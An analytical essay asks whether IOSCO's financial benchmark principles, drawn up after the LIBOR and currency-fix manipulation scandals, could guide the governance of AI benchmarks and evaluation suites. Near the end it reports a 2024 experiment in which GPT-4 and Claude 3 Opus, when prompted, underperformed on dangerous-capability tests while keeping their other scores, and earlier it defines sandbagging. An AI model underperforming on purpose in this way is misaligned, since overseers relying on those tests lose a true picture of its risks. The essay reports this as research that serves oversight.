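# What financial benchmark regulation could teach the governance of AI evaluation suites

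## What benchmarks do in finance and in AI

A benchmark is a published standard against which people measure something else. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a fixed surface that supported a levelling rod. In finance, a benchmark is a rate, price or index that contracts and funds refer to, such as an average interest rate or a share index. In artificial intelligence, it is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. In both fields, people with a stake in the number often help to produce it. Regulators saw the danger of this when they caught banks manipulating LIBOR, the interest rate used to price loans and derivatives worldwide. In 2013 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, responded with nineteen principles for running a financial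 benchmark. Whether those principles could also guide the people who run AI benchmarks depends first on what each kind of benchmark does.

### A loan that follows a published rate

IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) define a financial benchmark by three features. Somebody calculates a number periodically from one or more underlying things, such as interest rates or share prices. Somebody makes that number available to users, free or for a fee. The third feature, which separates a benchmark from other statistics, is that people use it to work out what they owe under a loan or other contract, to price a financial instrument, or to measure how an investment has performed.

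Take a company that borrows $10 million from a bank for five years. Neither side knows where interest rates will stand in year four, and neither wants to bet on it. So the loan agreement sets the interest at "benchmark plus 2%", and the two sides recalculate the payment every three months. The benchmark stands in for the general cost of borrowing; the 2% is the bank's margin and never changes. The interest for one quarter is then

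interest = $10,000,000 × (benchmark + 2%) × ¼

If the benchmark is 3%, the company pays 5% a year, or $125,000 for the quarter. If the published figure is 3.1% instead, the company pays $127,500, so the lender receives an extra $2,500 although neither party has done anything.

That is a small sum, but thousands of contracts can refer to the same benchmark. On $100 billion of loans, a shift of one hundredth of a percentage point (one basis point) changes the interest owed by $10 million a year. Any error in the benchmark therefore benefits either borrowers or lenders at the other's expense. The losers have little chance of noticing, because the interest is calculated from whatever figure is published.

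### A coding task and its score

The number in an AI benchmark comes from a test. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that the AI lab OpenAI released in August 2024 with the researchers who built an earlier version. The problems come from twelve open-source projects written in Python. Each began as a fault that a user reported and a programmer repaired, so a working repair already exists.

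OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one such problem from SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A user reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The AI model receives the text of that report, known as the problem statement, and a copy of the code from before the repair. It must edit the code to fix the fault without seeing the tests that will decide the result.

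After the model submits its edit, the testing software runs two groups of hidden tests. The first group failed before the original programmer's repair and passed afterwards. In this case, the test gives kernS the same expression and checks that the answer is 2x/(x-1). The second group passed both before and after the repair, and checks whether the model's edit broke something else. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Its score is the percentage of tasks solved. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 166 of 500 tasks, a score of 33.2%. A leaderboard lists models by score.

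A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to read files, run commands and hand in its edit. The harness is the software, prompts and tools through which somebody runs the model on the benchmark. The choice of harness can affect scores more than the choice of model. OpenAI noted that, on an easier selection of the same kind of tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The tester's settings also affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its main index with the model set to low effort and at 58 with maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task.

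The borrower and the bank in the example above can look up one agreed rate, but a model may have several scores on the same benchmark, each correct for the way it was run. For its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure, and it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores may differ from a lab's own.

### Capability, safety and combined scores

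SWE-bench Verified is a capability benchmark, which measures how well a model does something. Safety benchmarks measure how a model misbehaves, such as how often it produces toxic text or helps with a dangerous request. But Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about a hundred critical studies of benchmarking for the European Commission's research centre, cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks strongly track general capability. A lab could therefore present a model as safer when it is only more capable, a practice critics call "safetywashing".

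A high capability score can also serve as a warning. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether its models have become dangerous, because a model that can do software engineering unaided may also be able to act on its own in other ways. A lab may therefore want a high score for a product launch and a low one for a risk assessment, much as a bank may profit from a higher or a lower interest rate depending on the contracts it holds. Developers can also make a model underperform on a test deliberately, which researchers call "sandbagging".

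Testers often run several benchmarks together as an evaluation suite and merge the results into a single index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out how the company does this for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks:

index = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 9 × score 9)

Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score, and individual benchmarks have weights of 5% to 15%. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Elo is the scale used in chess to rate players from head-to-head results. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and, at a weight of 15%, contributes 7.5 points.

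Those weights are a judgment about what matters, and they can decide which model ranks first. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index on October 27, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Opus scored four points higher than Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and four points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks. Each benchmark had a weight of 15%. If the company had given all of that 30% to the science test, Opus would have lost 1.2 points relative to Astra and, on these rounded figures, would have fallen behind it.

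### How a score loses its meaning

Contamination occurs when an AI model is exposed during training to the tasks or answers on which it is later tested. Its score is then a poor measure of its ability, like the exam result of a student who has already seen the questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment that used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test how much of the benchmark they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and wrote out the correct fix, a tiny change to the rule that stops usernames from ending in a line break. Contamination can happen without bad faith, because the code is public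 and labs train on public code.

The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning test items the administrator keeps from the labs whose models it scores. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis.

Even a clean benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that top models score so high that it no longer separates them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that models exceeded 90% on MMLU, for years the standard multiple-choice exam for language models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted longer, but Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped its "Diamond" version from the index in September 2026 as saturated. By then, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had declared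 it obsolete to build benchmarks from text-only, easy-to-grade questions that experts can answer within hours. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in just eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct work. A model that failed all of these faulty tasks, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, and solved every other task would score roughly 84%. The best published score had by then reached 80.9%.

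Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, explains much of this: once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. A lab can raise its model's coding score by making the model better at programming or by training it on problems that resemble the test, and the second method may take fewer resources.

It is less clear how much damage the law does in practice. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Quanta Magazine interviews the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. The magazine describes researchers creating and solving new benchmarks "with clockwork regularity". Hardt is puzzled that the older ones worked at all. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that statistical theory would have researchers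 lock away their test data, but they put it on the internet and competed over it for years. The rankings held up anyway. When researchers assembled a deliberately messy collection of images, as unlike the ImageNet benchmark as they could make it, and trained the leading model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Their accuracy figures, however, do not carry over from one dataset to another.

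Hardt doubts that this luck will last. Language models train on huge, barely filtered portions of the web, so a worse model may simply have crammed harder for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same practice material before the test. Merged rankings bring a further trouble: adding weak models to some popular suites can change the order of the strong ones. (A weighted average of fixed scores avoids that, at the price of depending on its weights.)

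Any comparison with finance has to distinguish the order in which a benchmark ranks models from the level of their scores. A firm choosing between two coding tools needs to know only which is better. But a loan depends on the level of the benchmark rate, and a safety policy that takes effect when a model's score crosses a threshold depends on the level of that score. The level of an AI score carries over to new settings less reliably than the ranking does.

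### Who does what

The administrator of a financial benchmark is the organisation that controls how it is created and operated. IOSCO makes the administrator responsible for the benchmark, including its methodology (the written rules by which inputs become the published number), calculation and publication, even if a "calculation agent" does the arithmetic. Submitters, such as banks on a panel, provide information for the calculation. Subscribers buy the service, and the wider group of stakeholders also includes everyone who owns a contract that refers to the benchmark. IOSCO defined these terms only for finance, so the AI column below matches parties to them by the work they do.

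| Part | In finance | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the benchmark | Administrator | Academics, companies or labs that write the tasks and the scoring rule |
| Supplies inputs | Submitters, or markets that publish their prices | Experts and public code projects (tasks); labs (models, recommended settings, sometimes finished scores) |
| Calculates | Administrator or calculation agent | Whoever runs the models through a harness and grades the results |
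| Publishes | Administrator or a separate publisher | Leaderboard operators; labs in their launch announcements |
| Relies on the result | Borrowers, lenders, investors | Buyers of AI tools, labs, governments |

The second row fits least well. When Artificial Analysis tests a model itself, the lab provides access to the model and advice that the tester follows on some settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers. The lab doesn't submit a figure for the calculation. A lab that runs the benchmark in-house and publishes the result is much more like a bank submitting a rate, except that the lab's figure isn't combined with figures from others, as a bank's is in a panel rate.

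Different organisations can design the tests in a benchmark and compile the results. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page gives equal weight to three tests, one each from Cognition, the Laude Institute and Scale AI. Artificial Analysis compiles the index, and it adjusted the grading of one test. The roles are not fully separate, since Cognition also sells a coding agent. In AA-Briefcase, the graders are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose products compete on the index. Hardt's essay notes that such judges are biased in their own favour, and Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to reduce this bias. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that labs promote new models with these scores and companies use them to decide which tools to buy.

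One lab can also fill nearly every role in a benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review tasks from the original benchmark, set the rule for discarding bad ones and helped to build the new harness. It then tested its own model on the result using others' harnesses, published the scores and used the benchmark in its own risk assessments. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks reviewed, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI argued that scores had risen within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks rather than merely favoured easier ones. That is a good argument, and the company released the reviewers' annotations so that others could check it. But OpenAI still had a conflict of interest, because it decided which tasks were unfair and its own model was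 scored on the rest.

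## How LIBOR was manipulated and what the IOSCO principles require

The banks that supplied the figures for LIBOR had a similar conflict of interest on a far larger scale, because their own contracts depended on the rate. At least one of them, Barclays, also had an employee on the committee responsible for running LIBOR.

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without putting up security. It was a set of 150 rates, one for each combination of ten currencies and fifteen borrowing periods, from overnight to a year. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to these rates, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the British government's inquiry into the scandal. Most of these contracts were swaps, in which two parties exchange interest payments calculated on a sum that never changes hands, so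 the money at stake was much less than $300 trillion, though still enormous.

### The daily survey

Shortly before 11 a.m. on every London business day, each bank on a panel estimated the interest rate it would pay if it asked other banks for a loan of reasonable size at that moment and accepted what they offered. These banks were the submitters. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association, was the administrator. It wrote the question that the banks answered and chose the panels. Thomson Reuters, a data company, was the calculation agent. It collected the answers and calculated LIBOR from them.

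The question was hypothetical because no bank needed to borrow in every currency for every period every day. A bank could therefore quote a rate without having borrowed at it. For many of the 150 rates, there was hardly any borrowing, so the employee who submitted the quote had to use judgment. At Barclays, staff considered recent loans, news from brokers, central bank decisions and other banks' earlier quotes.

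Thomson Reuters put the quotes in order, discarded the top quarter and the bottom quarter, and averaged the rest. If there are sixteen banks, and q₁ to q₁₆ are their quotes from lowest to highest, then

LIBOR = (q₅ + q₆ + … + q₁₂) ÷ 8

Discarding the highest and lowest quotes partly protects the rate against a bank that quotes something absurd. Suppose the sixteen banks would honestly quote 3.00%, 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.15%, but the bank at 3.11% quotes 2.90% instead.

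| | Lowest four (discarded) | Middle eight (averaged) | Highest four (discarded) | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks honest | 3.00 to 3.03 | 3.04 to 3.11 | 3.12 to 3.15 | 3.075% |
| One bank quotes 2.90 | 2.90, then 3.00 to 3.02 | 3.03 to 3.10 | 3.12 to 3.15 | 3.065% |

The false quote never enters the average. But it takes up one of the four discarded places at the bottom, which moves the 3.03% quote into the middle group, and the honest 3.11% has gone. The average falls by (3.11 − 3.03) ÷ 8, or 0.01 of a percentage point. If the bank owes interest at LIBOR on $10 billion for three months, it saves

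$10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000

A quote of 3.02% lowers LIBOR as much as 2.90% would, and it looks ordinary. A bank whose honest quote was already among the lowest four could not push LIBOR down at all by itself. To move the rate further, a bank needed other banks to cooperate. If the bank at 3.10% also lowers its quote, LIBOR falls to 3.055% and the saving doubles.

The HM Treasury review considered two other formulas but recommended neither. One was the median, or middle quote, which would have made suspicious quotes easier to identify, but only because a single quote could move the result more. (In the evenly spaced example above, the median would move by the same amount as the average, but it can move more when there are gaps between the middle quotes.) The other was to pick one of the middle quotes at random, so that a cheat could never know whether a false quote would count.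 With so few banks on each panel, the rate would then have jumped about from day to day.

### Two motives for a false quote

Barclays was the first bank to settle with the regulators, in June 2012. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, found that Barclays had submitted false quotes for two reasons (*Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, 2012).

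One motive for the manipulation was traders' profit. From at least mid-2005, swaps traders in New York, London and Tokyo asked the employees who submitted Barclays' quotes to move them up or down to benefit the traders' contracts, sometimes almost daily. The traders asked in person, by email and by instant message, and a few put reminders in their electronic calendars. None tried to hide the requests from supervisors. The replies included "always happy to help" and "for you, anything", according to the CFTC (2012) announcement of the settlement. Some of the traders also worked with traders at other banks to move Euribor, a similar rate for the euro, on dates when many contracts reset.

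The other reason was reputation. The BBA published each bank's quote as well as the average, so a high quote suggested that other banks considered that bank a poor risk. During the financial crisis, from August 2007 to early 2009, Barclays' quotes were often among the highest, and the press began to ask what was wrong with it. Barclays believed that the other banks' quotes were too low, but senior managers told staff to bring its own quotes closer to them and not to stick its "head above the parapet". The employee who had been responsible for the dollar quotes since 1995 objected. In October 2008 he told his supervisor that he would fall into line "reluctantly, gradually and artificially" and would not be "posting honest prices".

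The traders wanted to move the average in whichever direction made them money, while the managers wanted only to lower their own bank's quote. The CFTC found no evidence that the managers meant to affect the published rate, although Barclays' quotes sometimes entered the calculation.

A remedy for one motive may not address the other. Separating traders from the staff who submit quotes does not stop senior managers from telling those staff what to submit. Delaying the publication of each bank's quote makes a high one less embarrassing, but a trader with a large position still gains if the average moves in the right direction. An AI lab that publishes a flattering score for its own model is more like Barclays' managers than its traders, because the score appears under the lab's name.

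### The fines and the Wheatley Review

Barclays agreed to pay $200 million to the CFTC and $160 million to the US Justice Department. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined it another £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because it settled early. In December 2012, the CFTC fined the Swiss bank UBS $700 million and the FSA fined it £160 million. Switzerland's regulator also made it hand over 59 million Swiss francs of profit. By February 2013, American and British regulators had fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in total, according to IOSCO.

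The CFTC charged Barclays with attempted manipulation and false reporting, so its case did not depend on how far the published rate had moved. The FSA also faulted the bank's controls. Barclays had no specific systems for checking its LIBOR quotes until December 2009. Three times, its compliance department received concerns about the quotes and failed to deal with them.

After the Barclays case, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a managing director at the FSA, to recommend reforms. In his report, published by HM Treasury in September 2012, he concluded that the two motives were dangerous because the system gave banks so much room to act on them. Quotes depended on judgment, and nobody regularly checked them against actual loans. In many currencies and periods, there were too few loans to check against.

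Oversight of LIBOR was also weak. The banks that supplied the quotes also used the rate, and they had a large part in overseeing the quotes. The BBA did not disclose who sat on its oversight committee or what the committee did about suspicious quotes. Submitting to LIBOR and administering it were not regulated activities in Britain, so the FSA could act only where the misconduct was connected to other business it regulated. In HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*, the minister Greg Clark concluded that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed".

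Wheatley still recommended repairing LIBOR rather than replacing it. He feared that a sudden switch would destabilise markets and cause lawsuits over existing contracts, and he saw no noticeable fall in LIBOR's use despite the scandal. (Regulators eventually retired it.) His ten-point plan called for replacing the BBA with a new administrator and regulating both the administrator and the submitting banks. Banks would have to support their quotes with transaction records, and the BBA would stop publishing rates for which too few transactions existed. It would also wait three months before publishing each bank's individual quotes. The delay would make a quote less useful as a sign of financial trouble and keep would-be manipulators from seeing what other banks had just quoted.

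Wheatley thought it unworkable in the short term to calculate LIBOR from actual loans instead of quotes, because on some days there might be no suitable loans. He also warned that a rate calculated from transactions is "not immune to manipulation", since a few deals at unusual prices can move it when trading is thin. Within a year, regulators were also worrying about a benchmark based on real trades in one of the world's busiest markets.

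### The 4 p.m. currency fix

Traders exchanged more than $5 trillion of currency a day in April 2013. The main benchmark for exchange rates was the WM/Reuters 4 p.m. London fix. For the most widely used currencies, its administrator, the WM Company, calculated the fix from actual trades on electronic platforms during a one-minute window, rather than from banks' estimates.

*Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* (2014), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), explains that the problem lay in how people used the 4 p.m. fix. The FSB is an international body that coordinates work on financial regulation. Many investment funds aim to match an index of shares or bonds from several countries. The index converts currencies at the 4 p.m. fix, so the fund wants to exchange its money at exactly that price. Shortly before 4 p.m., it places an order with a dealer, usually a bank, which agrees to trade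 at the fix before anyone knows what the price will be.

Suppose a fund orders €1 billion from a dealer that has promised to sell at the fix. The dealer must first buy the euros. If it pays an average of $1.3000 per euro and the fix is $1.3010, it makes $1 million. Its own buying helps push up the price. But the dealer has a legitimate reason to buy, so it is hard for an outsider to tell ordinary caution from manipulation. If several dealers tell one another about their clients' orders, they can also predict which way the price will probably move and trade accordingly.

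The FSB concluded that the dealers' incentive and opportunity mattered more than the method of calculation, although it noted that the two interact. Its working group had no access to evidence from the investigations then under way. One of those investigations ended in May 2015, when Barclays agreed to pay $400 million over attempted manipulation and false reporting of currency benchmarks. That brought Barclays' penalties in three benchmark cases, including LIBOR, to $715 million, according to the CFTC (2015).

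Some of the FSB's remedies concerned the calculation. It wanted a window longer than one minute, and market participants typically suggested five. A dealer would then have to push the price for longer, at greater cost, to have the same effect. Other remedies concerned the dealers' behaviour. The FSB wanted banks to stop sharing information about their positions and to charge clients openly for trading at the fix, through a fee or a spread between buying and selling prices. Dealers had often guaranteed the midpoint price for free, so they looked to profit from the movement of the fix instead.

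In AI, the closest equivalent to a real trade is an actual run of a model on a test, which is better evidence than a lab's opinion of its own model. But the currency dealers manipulated their benchmark with real trades, and a lab can similarly choose which runs to make and which to report.

### Nineteen principles in four groups

IOSCO set up a task force in response to the LIBOR investigations, but its principles cover financial benchmarks of every kind, including share indices. It consulted the public twice in early 2013 and published the final text that July. According to a later IOSCO statement, the FSB and the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed the principles as global standards that September.

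The last column of the table marks the principles that contain extra rules for benchmarks based on submissions.

| No. | Subject | What the administrator should do | Extra rules for submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| | **Governance** | | |
| 1 | Overall responsibility | Answer for every stage of the benchmark | |
| 2 | Third parties | Set standards for outside firms and monitor them | |
| 3 | Conflicts of interest | Identify, disclose and manage them | |
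| 4 | Control framework | Have written controls, competent staff and a whistleblowing channel | Yes |
| 5 | Internal oversight | Have a committee or similar body that challenges its work | Yes |
| | **Quality of the benchmark** | | |
| 6 | Design | Represent accurately what the benchmark measures | |
| 7 | Data sufficiency | Anchor the benchmark in an active market with real trades | |
| 8 | Hierarchy of data | Publish which inputs take priority and how it uses judgment | |
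| 9 | Transparency | Explain briefly how it reached each published figure | |
| 10 | Periodic review | Check whether the underlying market has changed | |
| | **Quality of the methodology** | | |
| 11 | Content | Publish the methodology and the reasons for it | Yes |
| 12 | Changes | Explain material changes and consult on them | |
| 13 | Transition | Plan for the benchmark's possible end | |
| 14 | Submitter code of conduct | Write one and accept figures only from those who follow it | The whole principle |
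| 15 | Data collection | Control how it gathers and protects outside data | |
| | **Accountability** | | |
| 16 | Complaints | Let users challenge a figure and investigate fairly | |
| 17 | Audits | Have an independent auditor check its compliance | |
| 18 | Audit trail | Keep records for five years | Yes |
| 19 | Regulators | Hand over records promptly on request | |

### Governance

Principle 1 makes the administrator responsible for the whole benchmark. Some respondents to the consultation thought this was too much responsibility for one party and wanted others to share it, but IOSCO kept it with the administrator.

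Principle 3 covers the administrator's own conflicts of interest. Staff who help to produce a benchmark shouldn't be paid more because the figure is high or low. Qualified employees should approve each figure before release, and the administrator should tell users about any material conflict, including one arising from its ownership. If there is a conflict of that kind, Principle 5 calls for an independent oversight body with a balance of users, subscribers and submitters. The BBA would have had difficulty meeting that standard because the panel banks had such a large part in overseeing their own quotes.

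A benchmark can be based on good data and still be poorly governed. When IOSCO (2014) reviewed the 4 p.m. fix, it found that WM needed to do more work on all five governance principles. WM relied on a conflict-of-interest policy from its parent company, State Street, that was not specific enough to the fix. A single employee decided who joined the informal group that oversaw the benchmark. The reviewers relied on WM's questionnaire answers and documents and did not visit the company, so they judged its policies more than its daily practice.

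### Quality of the benchmark

Principle 6 lists several things to consider when designing a benchmark, including the size of the market it measures relative to the volume of trading that refers to it. Hundreds of trillions of dollars of contracts referred to LIBOR, but banks did little of the lending it measured, and sometimes almost none.

Principle 7 comes closest to a fixed requirement. A benchmark should rest on an active market in which unconnected buyers and sellers make real trades. Several respondents thought this meant administrators could use only trade data. IOSCO replied that if an active market exists, one day's figure may be based mostly or even entirely on firm offers to buy and sell, or on extrapolation from earlier trades. It also accepted indices that are not meant to represent trades, such as measures of expected share price volatility, provided that the data come from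 a functioning market.

Under Principle 8, completed trades usually rank first and expert judgment last, but the order can vary. A firm offer from a serious buyer may be more informative than a single unusual trade.

Some respondents objected that IOSCO had assumed trades were more reliable than estimates without showing why. IOSCO agreed that a market "does not preclude manipulation", but argued that observable trades give users more confidence and help the authorities watch for abuse. IOSCO's position seems about right given the currency cases.

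Principle 9 requires administrators to publish, with each benchmark figure, a short explanation of the data and any judgment used. For a price benchmark, this includes the number and volume of trades and the range of prices. Administrators worried about cost and delay, so IOSCO allowed standard descriptions. But a general statement that the methodology permits judgment is not enough, because users should be able to see when someone has exercised it.

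### Quality of the methodology

Under Principle 11, the published methodology should let users decide whether a benchmark suits their purpose. It should explain how the benchmark is calculated, what its limitations are, and what the administrator will do if data run short. Some firms feared this would give valuable information to competitors, so IOSCO amended several other principles to clarify that transparency does not require full disclosure of proprietary information.

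Principle 12 requires an administrator to define in advance which changes to the methodology count as material. Before making a material change, the administrator must announce it, explain it and give users enough time to comment. It must then publish a summary of the comments and its response. Under Principle 13, administrators should plan for the end of a benchmark, perhaps by running the old and new versions side by side for a time, and encourage users to write a fallback into their contracts.

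Principle 14 addresses the conduct at Barclays most directly. The administrator writes a code of conduct for submitters, who must confirm every year that they follow it. The code covers who may send in figures and how the submitter checks them and prevents pay or trading interests from influencing them. It should also encourage submitters to provide all relevant data, which makes it harder for them to send in only the data that suits them.

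IOSCO compromised on whether traders could submit figures. Respondents argued that small firms could not separate their trading staff from the staff who submit figures, and that traders know the market best. IOSCO still thought traders' involvement increased the risk of manipulation. Its final text discourages submissions from trading and sales staff but permits them if the administrator is satisfied with the checks. Under Principle 15, the administrator should also look for corroborating data from other sources.

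A more basic objection to the code was that burdensome rules might drive away submitters, most of whom are volunteers, and leave a panel that represents the market less well. IOSCO acknowledged the risk but kept the code, hoping that a more trustworthy benchmark would attract participants. The same problem could arise with AI labs, which can also decline to take part.

### Accountability

A user who doubts a figure can complain under Principle 16, and the people who investigate must be independent of those who produced the figure. The auditor under Principle 17 may be an employee of the administrator if they are independent, but serious conflicts of interest call for an outside auditor. IOSCO does not recommend that administrators publish their audits.

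Principle 18 requires records of the data, any use of judgment, departures from the usual procedure and the identity of everyone involved. If a benchmark uses submissions, the submitters must also keep records, including their communications about the figures and individual traders' exposure to contracts based on the benchmark. An investigator can then compare a suspicious quote with the trading position that would have profited from it. By contrast, the CFTC found that Barclays had not required its staff to document how they arrived at their quotes.

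### What counts as a submission

Parts of Principles 4, 5, 11 and 18, and all of Principle 14, apply only to benchmarks based on submissions. IOSCO's definition of submissions excludes prices from regulated exchanges that must publish their trades, since outsiders can already see those prices. The reviewers of the 4 p.m. fix similarly decided that its data, which came automatically from trading platforms, were not submissions, so they did not apply these rules to WM.

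That exemption makes sense for a code of conduct on submitting quotes. But the dealers could still influence the fix by trading in the market that supplied the data. Interested parties may therefore be able to affect a benchmark even when it has no submitters.

An independent tester that runs AI models itself would also avoid most of the extra rules, even though a lab could have trained its model to do well on the test.

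### Comply or explain

IOSCO asks administrators to publish a statement every year on how far they comply with the principles. An administrator may depart from a principle if it explains how it achieves the same purpose another way. This arrangement, common in corporate governance, is called "comply or explain".

The principles also apply proportionately. What an administrator must do depends on the size and risks of the benchmark, and new benchmarks get some leeway so that the rules don't keep them out of the market. IOSCO gives several examples. A firm with too few employees to give people in conflicting roles separate managers can explain why and describe its other safeguards. A firm that publishes a very large number of figures can check a random sample instead of having someone sign off each one. Benchmarks that use data from regulated exchanges may need fewer controls, because the exchanges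 have their own. Proportionality does not weaken the requirement in Principle 7 for an active market.

Such a system depends on users being able to read the explanations, and early practice was uneven. When IOSCO checked a sample of benchmarks for a February 2015 report, it could find no published statement of compliance for just under half of the administrators (IOSCO, 2016). About half of the administrators said they had applied some principles proportionately, but their statements did not always make clear how far.

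IOSCO then surveyed administrators about what guidance they wanted. Of the 29 that replied, most favoured more help with the statements, while about half opposed more guidance on proportionality. Some of the rest wanted IOSCO to say which principles mattered most, but it declined. Instead it asked each administrator to name the principles it had applied proportionately and explain how and why. An administrator that claims "full compliance" should provide evidence.

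Large index companies now publish the statement routinely. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) announced its twelfth annual review, carried out by an outside accounting firm, in September 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on use of ESG indices as benchmarks* (2025), IOSCO has also used the principles to assess newer products, namely indices that rate companies on environmental, social and governance factors.

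### Recommended practice

The IOSCO principles are not law. IOSCO calls them "a set of recommended practices" and says that they do not override national rules. In 2013 most of its members did not regulate benchmark administrators or submitters. IOSCO encouraged them to consider doing so, and urged them more firmly to make benchmark manipulation an offence.

An administrator that ignored the principles might therefore face criticism or lose customers who expected it to follow them, but IOSCO could not fine it. Binding duties had to come from governments. The European Union built on the principles in its 2016 Benchmarks Regulation, and Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU (KPMG, 2024).

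## Whether an AI score is enough like a financial benchmark

The case for giving AI benchmarks rules like IOSCO's rests on four claims:

1. Important decisions depend on AI scores.
2. The labs whose models receive the scores can influence them.
3. The labs gain from doing so.
4. Rules like IOSCO's reduced the same problem in finance.

The argument depends most on the claim that the rules improved financial benchmarks. If the rules did little, the rest of the argument shows only that AI testing has a problem too.

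### Who relies on AI scores

Labs put scores at the centre of their launch announcements, and companies consult scores when choosing AI tools. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that engineers also use them to decide what to improve, operators and regulators to judge whether a model is ready for use, and journalists to report on AI progress. Investors look at scores too. The researcher Ehud Reiter writes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that high leaderboard positions were worth "real money" by 2025, mostly from investors, though he gives no figures.

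Benchmarks also have a role in the European Union's AI Act. Eriksson and colleagues expect suppliers of high-risk AI systems to use them to show that their products are accurate, robust and secure. Benchmarks will also help regulators decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month.

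Eriksson and colleagues provide the broadest survey of possible faults in such scores. They started from well-known critical papers, followed the citations, and kept about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was a fault in benchmarking. More than half dated from 2023 or later. They sorted the complaints into nine groups. But the survey can't show how common these faults are, because the reviewers were looking for criticism and left out most papers that only introduced a new test.

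One study covered by the survey also gives a reason to doubt that scores matter so much. It compared what doctors wanted from AI with existing medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the doctors' needs, and there were none for the most urgently requested tasks. A hospital that knows this has little reason to buy a product because of its score. It can also try the product, ask about the price and talk to other hospitals. None of these papers measures how much the score alone influences purchases or investments.

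The published rate determined the interest on a LIBOR loan without anyone's judgment. AI scores influence many decisions but determine few of them on their own.

### What a lab can do to its score, and what it gains

A lab can train its model on material that resembles the test, choose a favourable harness, or publish only its best run. In one respect, it has more power over its score than a bank had over LIBOR. A bank could shift LIBOR only slightly because its submission was averaged with those of other banks, but a lab's score isn't averaged with other labs' scores. If a lab gains five points by choosing a more favourable harness, its published score rises by five points.

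Outsiders can rarely check the result. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, which found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. A lab can also deliberately lower a score. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless capabilities. The experiment shows that a developer could hide a capability this way, but not that any lab has done so.

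Independent testers remove some of these opportunities by running the models themselves. They can control the harness and count every run, but they can't undo what the lab did in training.

The gain from a higher AI score is harder to measure than the gain from moving LIBOR, which banks could calculate. Deutsche Bank worked out that on September 30, 2008 it stood to gain or lose up to €68 million for each basis point that the rate moved, according to Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*. They estimate that LIBOR manipulation added $15.39 billion to the stock market value of the five most heavily punished banks between 2001 and 2010, of which $4.15 billion came from the banks' own attempts and the rest from manipulation by others. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of what a point on a coding benchmark is worth to a lab.

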